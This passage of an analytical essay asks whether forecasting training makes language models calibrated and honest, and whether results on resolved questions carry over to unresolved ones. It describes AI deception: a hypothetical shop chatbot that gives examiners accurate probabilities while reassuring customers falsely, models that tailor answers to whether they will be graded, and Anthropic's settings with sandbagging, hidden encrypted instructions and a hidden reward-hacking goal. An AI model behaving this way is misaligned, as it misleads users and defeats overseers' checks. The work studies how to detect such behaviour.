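Transfer was also uneven for a second forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which also started from Qwen3-8B and learned from OpenForecaster's training questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied it in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. On the standard test questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.093. On Al Jazeera questions with different themes and format, the AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above guessing, and the calibration error rose to 0.178. On sports questions from another outlet, the calibration error was 0.089, about the same as on the standard test.

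All of these questions were still about events in the news. If a model's confidence loses most of its value when the source and format of the questions change, the model may not have learned to judge its own answers in general. Better calibration on SimpleQA is some evidence that OpenForecaster learned a more general skill, but AUROC figures for the three benchmarks would be better evidence.

### Whether the questions need to be about the future

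The reward for calibrated confidence doesn't depend on when the answer became known. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same Brier-style reward on short-answer questions outside forecasting, but without the extra point for accuracy that OpenForecaster's reward includes.

Training on questions with immediately checkable answers can also produce the kind of transfer that OpenForecaster's developers report. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to state its confidence by training only on mathematics problems. On SimpleQA it got very few answers right, but it was much better calibrated than the model it started from, and about as well calibrated as much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.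 This shows that a model can become better calibrated about facts without any training on future events. The paper also calls the result proof that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge, but one test on one benchmark is not enough to prove that.

A poorly designed reward also has similar effects in mathematics and forecasting. OpenForecaster's confidence became worse than useless when the reward depended only on accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues explain that such rewards can harm calibration in mathematics too, because they penalize a confident mistake no more than a cautious one. In both subjects, whether the reward depends on the stated confidence seems to matter most.

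Future events might still make better training material. A good model solves many mathematics problems with near certainty, while forecasts give it practice at distinguishing a 30% chance from a 60% chance. New events also can't be in the model's original training text, so it can't earn the reward by remembering the answers. To test whether this matters, researchers could train three copies of one model with the same reward, one on mathematics, one on historical facts and one on resolved forecasts, and compare their confidence on SimpleQA. The three sets would have to be equally difficult, since a harder set might teach a model to state lower confidence.

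For honesty, the main advantage of waiting is that developers can reward the truth on questions that nobody can check at once, such as the state of a bearing. A program can check a mathematics answer immediately and correctly, so the model gains nothing there by learning which answers a grader favors. But waiting may not produce better-calibrated numbers than training on mathematics problems would.

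### Why a calibrated model can still mislead

Forecasting training might improve a model's answers to other questions by making it calibrated about them, by leading it to express uncertainty without being asked, or by stopping it from saying things it believes to be false. The benchmark results concern only calibration.

These results show little about whether the model volunteers its doubts, because the test prompts require it to state them. Sarfati and colleagues reproduce two prompts from OpenForecaster's dataset. Each requires a probability between 0 and 1, explains the Brier-style score and includes an instruction to maximise it. A model could learn to answer such prompts well and still sound certain in a conversation where nobody asks for a number.

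Neither calibration nor a habit of expressing doubt would stop a model from lying. Suppose a shop's chatbot has had forecasting training. An examiner asks it for the probability that a certain television has 8K resolution, and it says 5%. Of every 100 televisions to which it gives that number, five have 8K. The shop then tells the chatbot to sell the remaining stock. When a customer asks about the same television, the chatbot says it can't be completely sure but is fairly confident that the set has 8K.

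The reply expresses uncertainty, which may make the chatbot seem more trustworthy, but the chatbot assigns the claim a probability near zero. Its calibration score stays perfect because nobody scores its sales conversations. If a later stage of training rewards sales, the chatbot can do best on both calibration and sales by giving accurate probabilities to examiners and false assurances to customers. The same gap between checked and unchecked answers appears in the impossibility theorems.

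Ren and colleagues found that models with more accurate beliefs were, if anything, less honest under pressure, which also suggests that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

Still, learning to state accurate probabilities could make a model more honest in one respect. To score well, a model has to use whatever information it has about its own reliability when it states a probability. Training on thousands of questions this way might strengthen the connection between what the model has worked out and what it says. Testing that requires measuring the model's information without relying on its answers.

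### Comparing a forecaster's words with its internal activity

Sarfati and colleagues used probes of Eternis-Forecaster 8B's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its forecasts was to be right. These estimates had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. They conclude that the overconfidence comes mainly from how the model reports its confidence, rather than from a lack of internal information about whether it will be right.

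The results don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers trained the probe on forecasts whose correctness they knew, so it could learn to assign 70% to the internal activity that accompanies a claim of 93%. Anyone could make the same correction from a table of past results, without access to the model's internal activity. The probe was also no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, since both had AUROCs of about 0.76. This comparison gives no sign that the internal activity contained information about which forecasts were right beyond what the stated confidence already conveyed.

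The comparison with two general-purpose models is more interesting. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air without changing the models themselves.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes on the GLM models picked up information about which forecasts were right that was missing from the models' stated confidence. This difference remained significant for GLM-4.5-Air, but not for GLM-4.7-Flash, after removing cases in which the written reasoning gave away the answer or a probability. Forecasting training may have taught Eternis-Forecaster to express information that the GLM models have but don't state. That would be a small gain in honesty, in the sense of reporting the confidence one has. But the models come from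 different families, so the gap between them could have other causes. Using the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B and Eternis-Forecaster would be a fairer test.

The paper also calls its probes "lie detectors". In this part of the study, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the model's prompt and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated attempts at the same prompt. A probe's output matched the direction of the forecast's change in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

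Some of the 107 may be due to chance, because each forecast was an average of only three attempts. If a model's attempts at the same question vary with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, chance alone would move about 460 of the 1,303 averages by more than 5 points. In those cases the missing article would not have caused the change, so the reasoning would have no effect of it to reflect. The probe's result could still match the direction of the change, because it is computed from the same attempts.

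In a second test, the researchers inserted a fabricated news article. The model was worryingly gullible, but it rarely concealed its use of the article. It adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

An explanation that omits an influence can mislead a reader without being a lie. Eternis-Forecaster had no incentive to hide an article, and it may have been unable to identify which article had changed its forecast. When researchers made a larger version of the model answer immediately, without reasoning, its answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Much of the written reasoning may therefore justify a forecast the model had already reached.

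### Holding back a kind of question

In 2021, Christiano proposed a more direct test of whether a model reports what it knows. He imagined a model that has learned English and French separately by predicting text in both. People who speak only English can check its answers about French grammar with a textbook and about literal meanings with a dictionary, but they can't judge a speaker's tone. The experimenters train the model on questions about grammar and meaning, and bilingual people supply answers to those questions but none about tone. The experimenters then ask the model whether a French speaker sounds angry or sad, and the bilingual people grade its answers.

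The model must already use tone to predict what a French speaker will write next, so a wrong answer about tone suggests that it failed to report what it knows rather than that it didn't know. Christiano recommended comparing two models on the same subject, only one of which was trained on it, because tone may be harder than grammar. He also suggested using a model that plays the board game Go. Experimenters could judge from its moves whether it understands that a group of stones is safe, then ask it whether the group is safe.

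Christiano also suggested training the model to give plausible answers on the held-back subject. A commenter objected that a model could do well in this training at any level of accuracy, from complete honesty to fluent invention, so the training wouldn't single out the honest model. Christiano replied that a model has to understand a great deal to stay consistent however people question it, and that telling the truth may then be easier than inventing answers.

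Experimenters could train a model on resolved forecasting questions, then test it on held-out questions about facts it demonstrably uses in its forecasts. For example, they could train a system to predict bridge closures and then ask it which bearings have already cracked. If its forecasts clearly depend on cracks that it fails to report, the training has improved its predictions without making it more open.

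### Testing models that have a reason to lie

A model that passes Christiano's test may still lie when lying benefits it. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built five settings for studying this. They define a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false. Two of the settings use the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three use Claude models that the researchers or their colleagues had trained to conceal something.

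| Setting | What the model lies about | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts that its assigned role gives it a reason to hide | It answers truthfully without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Answers to users who seem to plan harm | It answers the same questions correctly when users ask neutrally |
| Password Lock | Mathematics problems, unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them when given the password |
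| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it follows but denies knowing about | It obeys new instructions in the same code |
| Hidden goal | Its training to exploit flaws in an automatic grader | It sometimes reveals the goal under special prompting |

The encrypted instructions most resemble the bridge bearings, because the model can read something its overseers can't. The evidence is weaker for Password Lock, where the model might believe some of its wrong solutions are correct.

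Wang and colleagues trained the models on unrelated conversations in which an assistant admits to having harmful instructions or to having lied earlier. They used no examples of honest or dishonest answers from these settings, since overseers wouldn't have such examples in the cases that matter most. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. The best combination reached nearly 80% or more in three settings. Getting models to reveal the hidden goal was much harder, with honesty rates of 36% after the training and 10% with prompting.

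They also tried to detect the lies by asking a model to judge whether its own earlier statements were true. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which here means the chance of ranking a lie as more suspicious than an honest statement. Using a model with the honesty training as the judge raised the average to 0.88. Probes for signs of truth in the models' internal activity did worse than these simple questions.

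Training on resolved forecasts could replace the honesty conversations in this study. The comparison would need a control, because almost any further training might undo a model's training to lie. Wang and colleagues used training on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text as controls, and the honesty training worked clearly better. If forecasting training also worked better than these controls, it would have taught something closer to honesty than to calibration. With 300 questions for each kind of training, a rise in honesty from 27% to 37% would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

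The published tests of OpenForecaster and Eternis-Forecaster don't show whether forecasting training makes a model less likely to lie, because they measure forecasts, calibration and faithful reasoning without giving the models a reason to lie. Researchers could run a first test without any new training, since OpenForecaster 8B, the Qwen3-8B model it was trained from and the MASK questions are all public. They could first ask neutral questions to check that each model answers correctly, then give both models the same reasons to lie and count how often each one does.

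## Whether questions that resolve represent questions that never do

Even the MASK questions have answers that researchers can look up. Nobody will ever learn the answers for the county's 40 doomed bridges, or for many of the questions on which people most want honest advice. Whether training on resolved questions helps with questions that never resolve depends on how the two kinds differ.

### How resolution selects questions

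OpenForesight, the dataset behind OpenForecaster, began as 744,963 draft questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports how many survived each step.

| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| A model drafted the question from a news article | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles it | 295,274 |
| It is the best question from that article | 157,260 |
| The text does not give the answer away | 150,500 |
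| The answer is not a number | 62,279 |
| It resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Dropping numerical answers removed more than half of the questions that had survived the earlier steps. The instructions also asked for answers copied word for word from the article, usually one to three words long, which rules out almost any question that starts with "why". People's names make up about 45% of the answers and places another 20%. (The counts behind these shares add up to more than 52,183, so they probably come from an earlier stage of filtering.)

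The researchers filtered the test questions further, keeping only the 85% that a model with web search could answer. This removes broken questions, but it also removes any whose answer is hard to find.

Prediction markets select questions differently, because people must want to bet on them. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's questions by topic. Of the 914 from Polymarket, 468 are about sport, 188 about politics, 154 about business and the economy, 15 about science and technology, and 3 about health. Metaculus has a broader mix, with 172 of its 722 questions on science and technology. Manifold's users also ask about their own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym today.

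An unbalanced dataset can still teach general skills. Paleka and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, has many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn visual features that work on other pictures. They see little evidence so far that forecasting benchmarks generalise similarly.

### Kinds of questions that never resolve

Questions can fail to resolve for several reasons. Each kind of unresolved question in this table has a similar question that does resolve, and it is tempting to train on that one instead.

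| Kind | Example | Similar question that resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | How many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate? | How many died? |
| Hidden state | Does this AI system aim to avoid being retrained? | Did it resist retraining in a test? |
| Disputed concept | Is this post misinformation? | Did moderators remove it? |
| Destroyed evidence | Were the bearings on a demolished bridge cracked? | Were they cracked on a bridge that crews opened? |
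| Outcome too late to matter | How many people will pandemics kill in the next century? | How many will they kill next year? |

These categories overlap, because a forecast's outcome can come late and the evidence for it can be gone by then. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that old long-range forecasts can be impossible to check because nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more.

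The similar question can also suggest the opposite of the truth. Suppose people forecast COVID-19 deaths with and without a government mask mandate. One of the forecasts will resolve. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is bad, so the difference between the forecasts doesn't measure the effect of the mandate alone. Say a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, causing 400,000 and 200,000 deaths without a mandate, and a mandate would prevent a tenth of the deaths in either. The government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. Accurate forecasts would then be 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without. A model trained to make both forecasts well would give these numbers, and anyone who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the mandate causes 84,000 deaths.

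Waiting doesn't help with questions about hidden states, because a test shows only what a system did in the test. A system with the goal of avoiding retraining might cooperate because resisting would lead to retraining. Waiting also doesn't help with disputed concepts, because everyone may agree on the facts of a post and still disagree about whether to call it misinformation.

### What a good record implies about the rest

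Suppose 30% of a model's questions resolve, and it answers 90% of those correctly. Those correct answers are 27% of all its answers. Its answers to the other 70% of questions could be anything from all wrong to all right, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

In general, if a share r of questions resolve and a share a of the answers to them are right, overall accuracy lies between

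ra and ra + (1 − r).

The gap between these limits is 1 − r, whatever the model's score. Asking ten times as many questions of the same kinds would make the 90% estimate more precise, but the gap would still be 70 points. On the unresolved questions alone, the limits are 0% and 100%.

Narrowing this range requires either new evidence or an assumption about how the two groups are related. If we assume that accuracy on the unresolved questions is at most 20 points lower, overall accuracy is at least 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70%, or 76%. Of those 76 points, 49 come from the unresolved questions, where accuracy is assumed rather than measured.

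The county could replace some of the assumption with evidence by paying to open 10 of the 40 doomed bridges, chosen at random after the system has reported on all of them. If 10 or more of the 40 reports were wrong, there would be less than a 4% chance that all 10 checked reports were right. So if all 10 are right, that is good evidence that at most 9 of the 40 are wrong. This inference depends on choosing the bridges at random, and the questions that end up on Polymarket or in a newspaper aren't chosen that way.

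### What could connect the two groups

One reason to expect similar performance on questions that resolve and questions that don't is that both need the same skills. A forecaster who has learned to check how often similar things happen, weigh conflicting reports and avoid overconfidence can do the same on a question that never resolves. But some questions need other skills. Practice at naming prime ministers doesn't obviously help a model describe its own aims or decide what counts as misinformation. Even within forecasting, practice at giving names did not help OpenForecaster's starting model with yes-or-no questions.

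Shared subject matter is a stronger connection in the bridge example. The same physics governs the bearings on all 100 bridges, so vibrations that reveal a crack on one should reveal a crack on another. This reasoning fails if whether a bearing is cracked affects which bridges crews inspect. Suppose the county is demolishing the 40 uninspected bridges because they are in the worst condition, and 60% of them have cracked bearings, compared with 20% of the inspected ones. Training on the inspected bridges would not penalize a system for forecasting 20% whenever the data are unclear. On the other 40, that forecast would have an average Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.24 for forecasting 60%.

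The most promising reason to expect honesty on resolved questions to carry over to unresolved ones is that the model may not know which questions will be checked. If it can't tell, it can't be honest only on the ones that will be. It may still be less accurate on the unresolved questions, but any dishonesty there should also show up on the resolved ones.

In current datasets, though, a model could easily tell which questions will be checked. OpenForesight questions include a named source that will settle them, a date and a required answer format. The sample question about Ukraine's prime minister, for example, specifies an announcement by parliament by 17 July 2025 and requires the person's full name. A user who asks whether a colleague's argument is sound supplies none of this. A model could infer from the missing source and date that its answer will be judged only on the impression it makes,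 and an evaluation simulator would tailor its answer to that.

Developers could make it harder for a model to tell which questions will be checked by leaving the source and date out of a random half of the training questions while still grading them on the outcome. Each question would still need enough detail to have one clear answer. The model could often still tell from the content, since it can work out that nobody will ever observe what would have happened under a different policy.

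### What human forecasters show

People have made forecasts over much longer periods than any language model has existed. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of their forecasts could be scored only in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were.

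Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. The scores are low partly because most countries' nuclear status and borders stayed the same.

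| Topic | Specialists | Others | Extra error per additional year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists' forecasts were significantly better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Errors grew on both topics as forecasts looked further ahead, and they grew two and a half times as fast on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on one subject without measurably improving them on another, even when the same people answer both sets of questions in the same format.

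The study is small, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Its nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters worked quickly, and their scale had no values between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-changing topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The results also depend on the one course history took. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war.

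Disagreements about even more distant events can persist despite extensive discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated short-run and long-run threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, yet neither changed the other's views much.

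Short-run results can't show which of two long-run views is right if people with both views expect the same next few years. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe within 75 years at 1% and another puts it at 20%, each spreading the risk evenly. The first gives a 99.96% chance of three years without a catastrophe and the second gives 99.1%. Three years without one would therefore raise the odds that the first person is right, rather than the second, by less than 1%.

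Other short-run questions, such as how fast AI systems will improve, could be more informative if the two sides disagree about them. A correlation between near-term accuracy and long-run estimates would still be hard to establish, because with 100 forecasters, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. If a correlation were found, it would show which long-run views accurate forecasters tend to hold, but treating those views as more likely to be true would require assuming that short-run skill carries over to long-run questions.

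People are a reasonable guide to how quickly knowledge of the world goes stale, since that depends largely on the world, but a poor guide to how a model behaves when its answers aren't graded. Tetlock's specialists had not learned their habits from thousands of scored answers, as a trained model would have. He and his colleagues suspected that career incentives might lead specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study. On nuclear weapons, the specialists overestimated the risk less than the others did, but they answered anonymously and their answers were going to be scored. All the questions in the table also eventually resolved, so even this evidence covers only questions whose answers arrive late.

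### Scoring answers without an outcome

If a question will never resolve, developers can still compare a model's answers with one another or with other forecasters' answers. The three main ways to do this can each produce a reward, but each relies on an assumption in place of the outcome.

#### Checking for contradictions

Probabilities have to obey certain rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a treaty a 40% chance of being signed by 2028 and a 70% chance of not being signed by then. A bettor could sell someone who trusted those probabilities two bets, one on each outcome, for 40 cents and 70 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. The guaranteed 10-cent profit measures how inconsistent the two probabilities are, and it can be calculated before 2028.

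OpenForecaster's developers used ten checks of this kind on questions resolving as late as 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* states that training improved consistency by 44% on a measure based on such profits and by 19% on a statistical measure. The paper's detailed results show improvements of only 15% and 4%. These smaller figures are safer to rely on because they match the averages of the ten separate results to within rounding.

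| Check | Change in profit-based violations | Change in statistical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of two events together | −75% | −42% |
| An event and its consequence | −67% | −39% |
| The same question reworded | −33% | −17% |
| An event and its opposite | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | −15% | −4% |

The model got worse at the simplest check, which compares its probabilities for an event and for its opposite. It may be giving a low number whenever it is unsure, such as 30% for both. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by checking whether the two probabilities now add up to less than 100%.

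Using consistency as a score assumes that mistakes cause contradictions. According to the paper, earlier work found that consistency and forecasting accuracy correlate strongly. That correlation may not hold if a model is trained to be consistent, because it can become consistent without learning anything about the world. It could pick one detailed future and assign a probability of 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. Its answers would never contradict each other, but it would be wildly overconfident.

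Removing a contradiction between forecasts can make them less accurate. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, where f is the chance per year, which gives about 10% over 5 years and 40% over 25. A forecaster says 30% for 5 years and 40% for 25. If the risk is constant, 30% over 5 years implies 83% over 25, so the two answers conflict. Raising the 25-year forecast to 83% would make them consistent, but the 25-year forecast was the accurate one and would now be far too high.

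#### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. People with strong records are divided into two teams that can't communicate, and each person is scored by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If people expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

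They first tried the idea on ten questions with known outcomes, on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered $100 bonuses.

| Group | What earned a bonus | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 423 people | Being close to the outcome | −0.53 |
| 428 people | Being close to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
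| 433 people | Luck | −0.34 |

The errors are on a standardised scale, so only the differences between them matter. Rewarding people for predicting the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome, and both worked clearly better than no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, rewarding outcome predictions did slightly better (−0.61 compared with −0.51).

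This is encouraging, but the experiment still depended on real outcomes. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on what actually happened, which gave them a reason to be accurate, and the other participants were predicting the panel's forecasts. No such panel exists for a question that never resolves.

A second study came closer to that case. In August 2020, 22 forecasters on two teams estimated how 13 policies, such as closing schools, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Most of the ranking fits later research, though several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy.

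The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the count was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same models and news reports, so agreement between them was weak evidence that they were right. An error in the totals doesn't prove that the ranking of policies was wrong, but reciprocal scoring couldn't have revealed an error in either.

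Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, by about 15% on average. Their incentive to do so is easy to calculate. If a forecaster's estimate is t, the expected average of the others is m, and being close to them counts π for every α that the forecaster cares about the truth, the best report is

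(αt + πm)/(α + π).

Karger and colleagues argue that t and m should usually be the same, since a forecaster with no special information has no reason to expect other forecasters' answers to differ from its own. But if the bridge system predicts that everyone else will miss a crack, it does best to move its answer towards theirs, as it does when engineers grade by hunch. If its only goal is the reward, it does best to match their answer exactly.

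Their remedy for private information is a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. For the bridges, a large team would help only if the other forecasters understood the vibration data, which no engineer does. Developers could fill the team with copies of the system instead, but the copies would share its mistakes.

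Copies could also settle on an answer that takes no effort. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They can win by all giving a careful estimate of 500 million, a quick estimate of 100 million, or zero, which takes no work. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does careful, honest work, only the careful estimate is a safe choice. To meet that condition with AI systems, one would have to start with a model already known to be honest.

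The method may still be useful for questions that people now debate without any accountability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring, for judging things like the quality of an explanation or the value of a policy.

#### Letting the last forecaster decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without the outcome ever being known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. It pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and the others according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

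Suppose the final forecast for Bridge 12 is an 80% chance of cracks, and a forecaster moved the market from 50% to 70%. The market scores a forecast q by

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is −0.693 for 50% and −0.526 for 70%. The forecaster earns the difference, 0.167. Moving the market to 30% would have lost 0.341, and repeating 50% would have earned nothing. This last feature matters because people in other schemes can often profit by all giving the same empty answer.

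The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so the final forecast should contain the most information and can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough others forecast after a person, that person does best by reporting honestly, provided everyone else does too. The proof doesn't show whether people or models would actually come to report honestly.

The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from the same starting beliefs and that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. Copies of one model are bound to break the second assumption. Suppose a bearing is equally likely to be cracked or sound, and a certain sensor reading is twice as likely if it is cracked. One such reading justifies a 67% forecast that the bearing is cracked. Ten independent readings justify odds of 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%. If ten copies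 see the same reading and treat it as ten independent ones, the market closes at 99.9% when the evidence justifies only 67%, and it rewards most of them for pushing the forecast up.

### Why a shared error passes all three

Suppose every copy of the bridge system has wrongly learned that fresh paint means sound bearings. When asked about a freshly painted bridge with cracked bearings, each copy gives a 5% chance of cracks and a 95% chance of none, so its two answers are consistent. The copies predict one another perfectly, so reciprocal scoring rewards them. In a self-resolving market, the final copy agrees with the rest, and anyone who had reported the cracks would have lost money.

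All three methods calculate a score from the reports alone. If the reports would be the same whether or not the bearing was cracked, the score would be the same too, no matter how the formula was refined.

Similar methods have the same limit. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses other people's forecasts as a noisy substitute for the outcome and corrects for the estimated error. On 14 sets of human forecasts, this recovered people's true scores better than other methods that lacked the outcomes. But the method works only if we know whether the events in a set happen more or less than half the time. Otherwise, it can't distinguish honest forecasts from their mirror image, in which everyone says 30% instead of 70%, because the forecasts agree equally well in both cases. Liu and colleagues also assume that forecasters have no shared side information, because they consider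 truthful scoring impossible otherwise.

Copies can share dishonest answers just as easily as mistaken ones. If every copy has learned what the engineers believe about painted bridges, the copies can easily coordinate by giving answers the engineers would accept. A group of evaluation simulators could score very well on all three methods.

These methods are better at catching errors that forecasters don't share, such as those caused by carelessness, random variation or one model's quirks. Models from different developers, given different evidence, would share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but they learn from much of the same text. Occasionally opening a bearing to check the forecast would still be worth more than further agreement among the models.

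### Holding back the questions that resolve late

Since researchers can't score a model on questions that never resolve, they could test it on questions that almost didn't. They would train it only on questions that resolve quickly and routinely, then measure how much of the benefit remains on questions less like those.

| Group | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and scheduled | Who wins a vote next week | Training, with some kept for testing |
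| Slow but scheduled | Whether a company meets a target next year | Testing only |
| Resolved by accident | What a minister privately advised, until an archive opens | Testing only |

The last group is the closest to questions that never resolve, because nobody could count on an answer when the question arose. For example, a demolition worker might settle such a question for the county by finding a cracked bearing in the scrap. But answers that emerge by accident are also a biased sample. People leak documents that reveal misconduct more often than documents that reveal nothing, so a model could do well by always suspecting misconduct. Archives that open whole batches of files on a fixed date are a better source, because they also settle the cases in which nothing happened.

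Late questions are harder anyway, so a lower score on them would not show that training had failed to carry over. The researchers should measure how much the trained model improves on its untrained version in each group. OpenForecaster's monthly results offer a limited version of this comparison. Its scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025, but it beat its untrained version throughout. The August result rests on only 47 questions, though, and the months differed in the age of the model's knowledge rather than in how certain the questions were to resolve.

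A convincing test needs many more questions. Suppose training improves the Brier score by 0.025 on quick questions, as it did for the Polymarket model, and by half as much on late ones. If the improvement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between the two groups would reach twice its standard error with about 3,200 questions in each. A backtest could include that many slow, scheduled questions. Collecting that many accidental ones would be hard, so a test on them could probably detect only a large drop.

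The researchers could adapt the shop experiment to test honesty as well as accuracy. They would give the model evidence that settles some of the held-back questions, and ask each question once with a source and date for the answer and once without. If the model reports the evidence faithfully only when the question names a source and date, its honesty depends on whether the question looks likely to be graded.

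The results would replace part of the assumption in the earlier calculation. Suppose the model is right on 90% of quick questions and 82% of accidental ones, a drop of 8 points. If the drop from quick to never-resolving questions is at most twice that, the model is right on at least 74% of never-resolving questions, and its overall accuracy is at least 79%, compared with the earlier minimum of 27%. A sceptic could argue that the drop might be five times the 8 points, which would lower the minimum to 62%.
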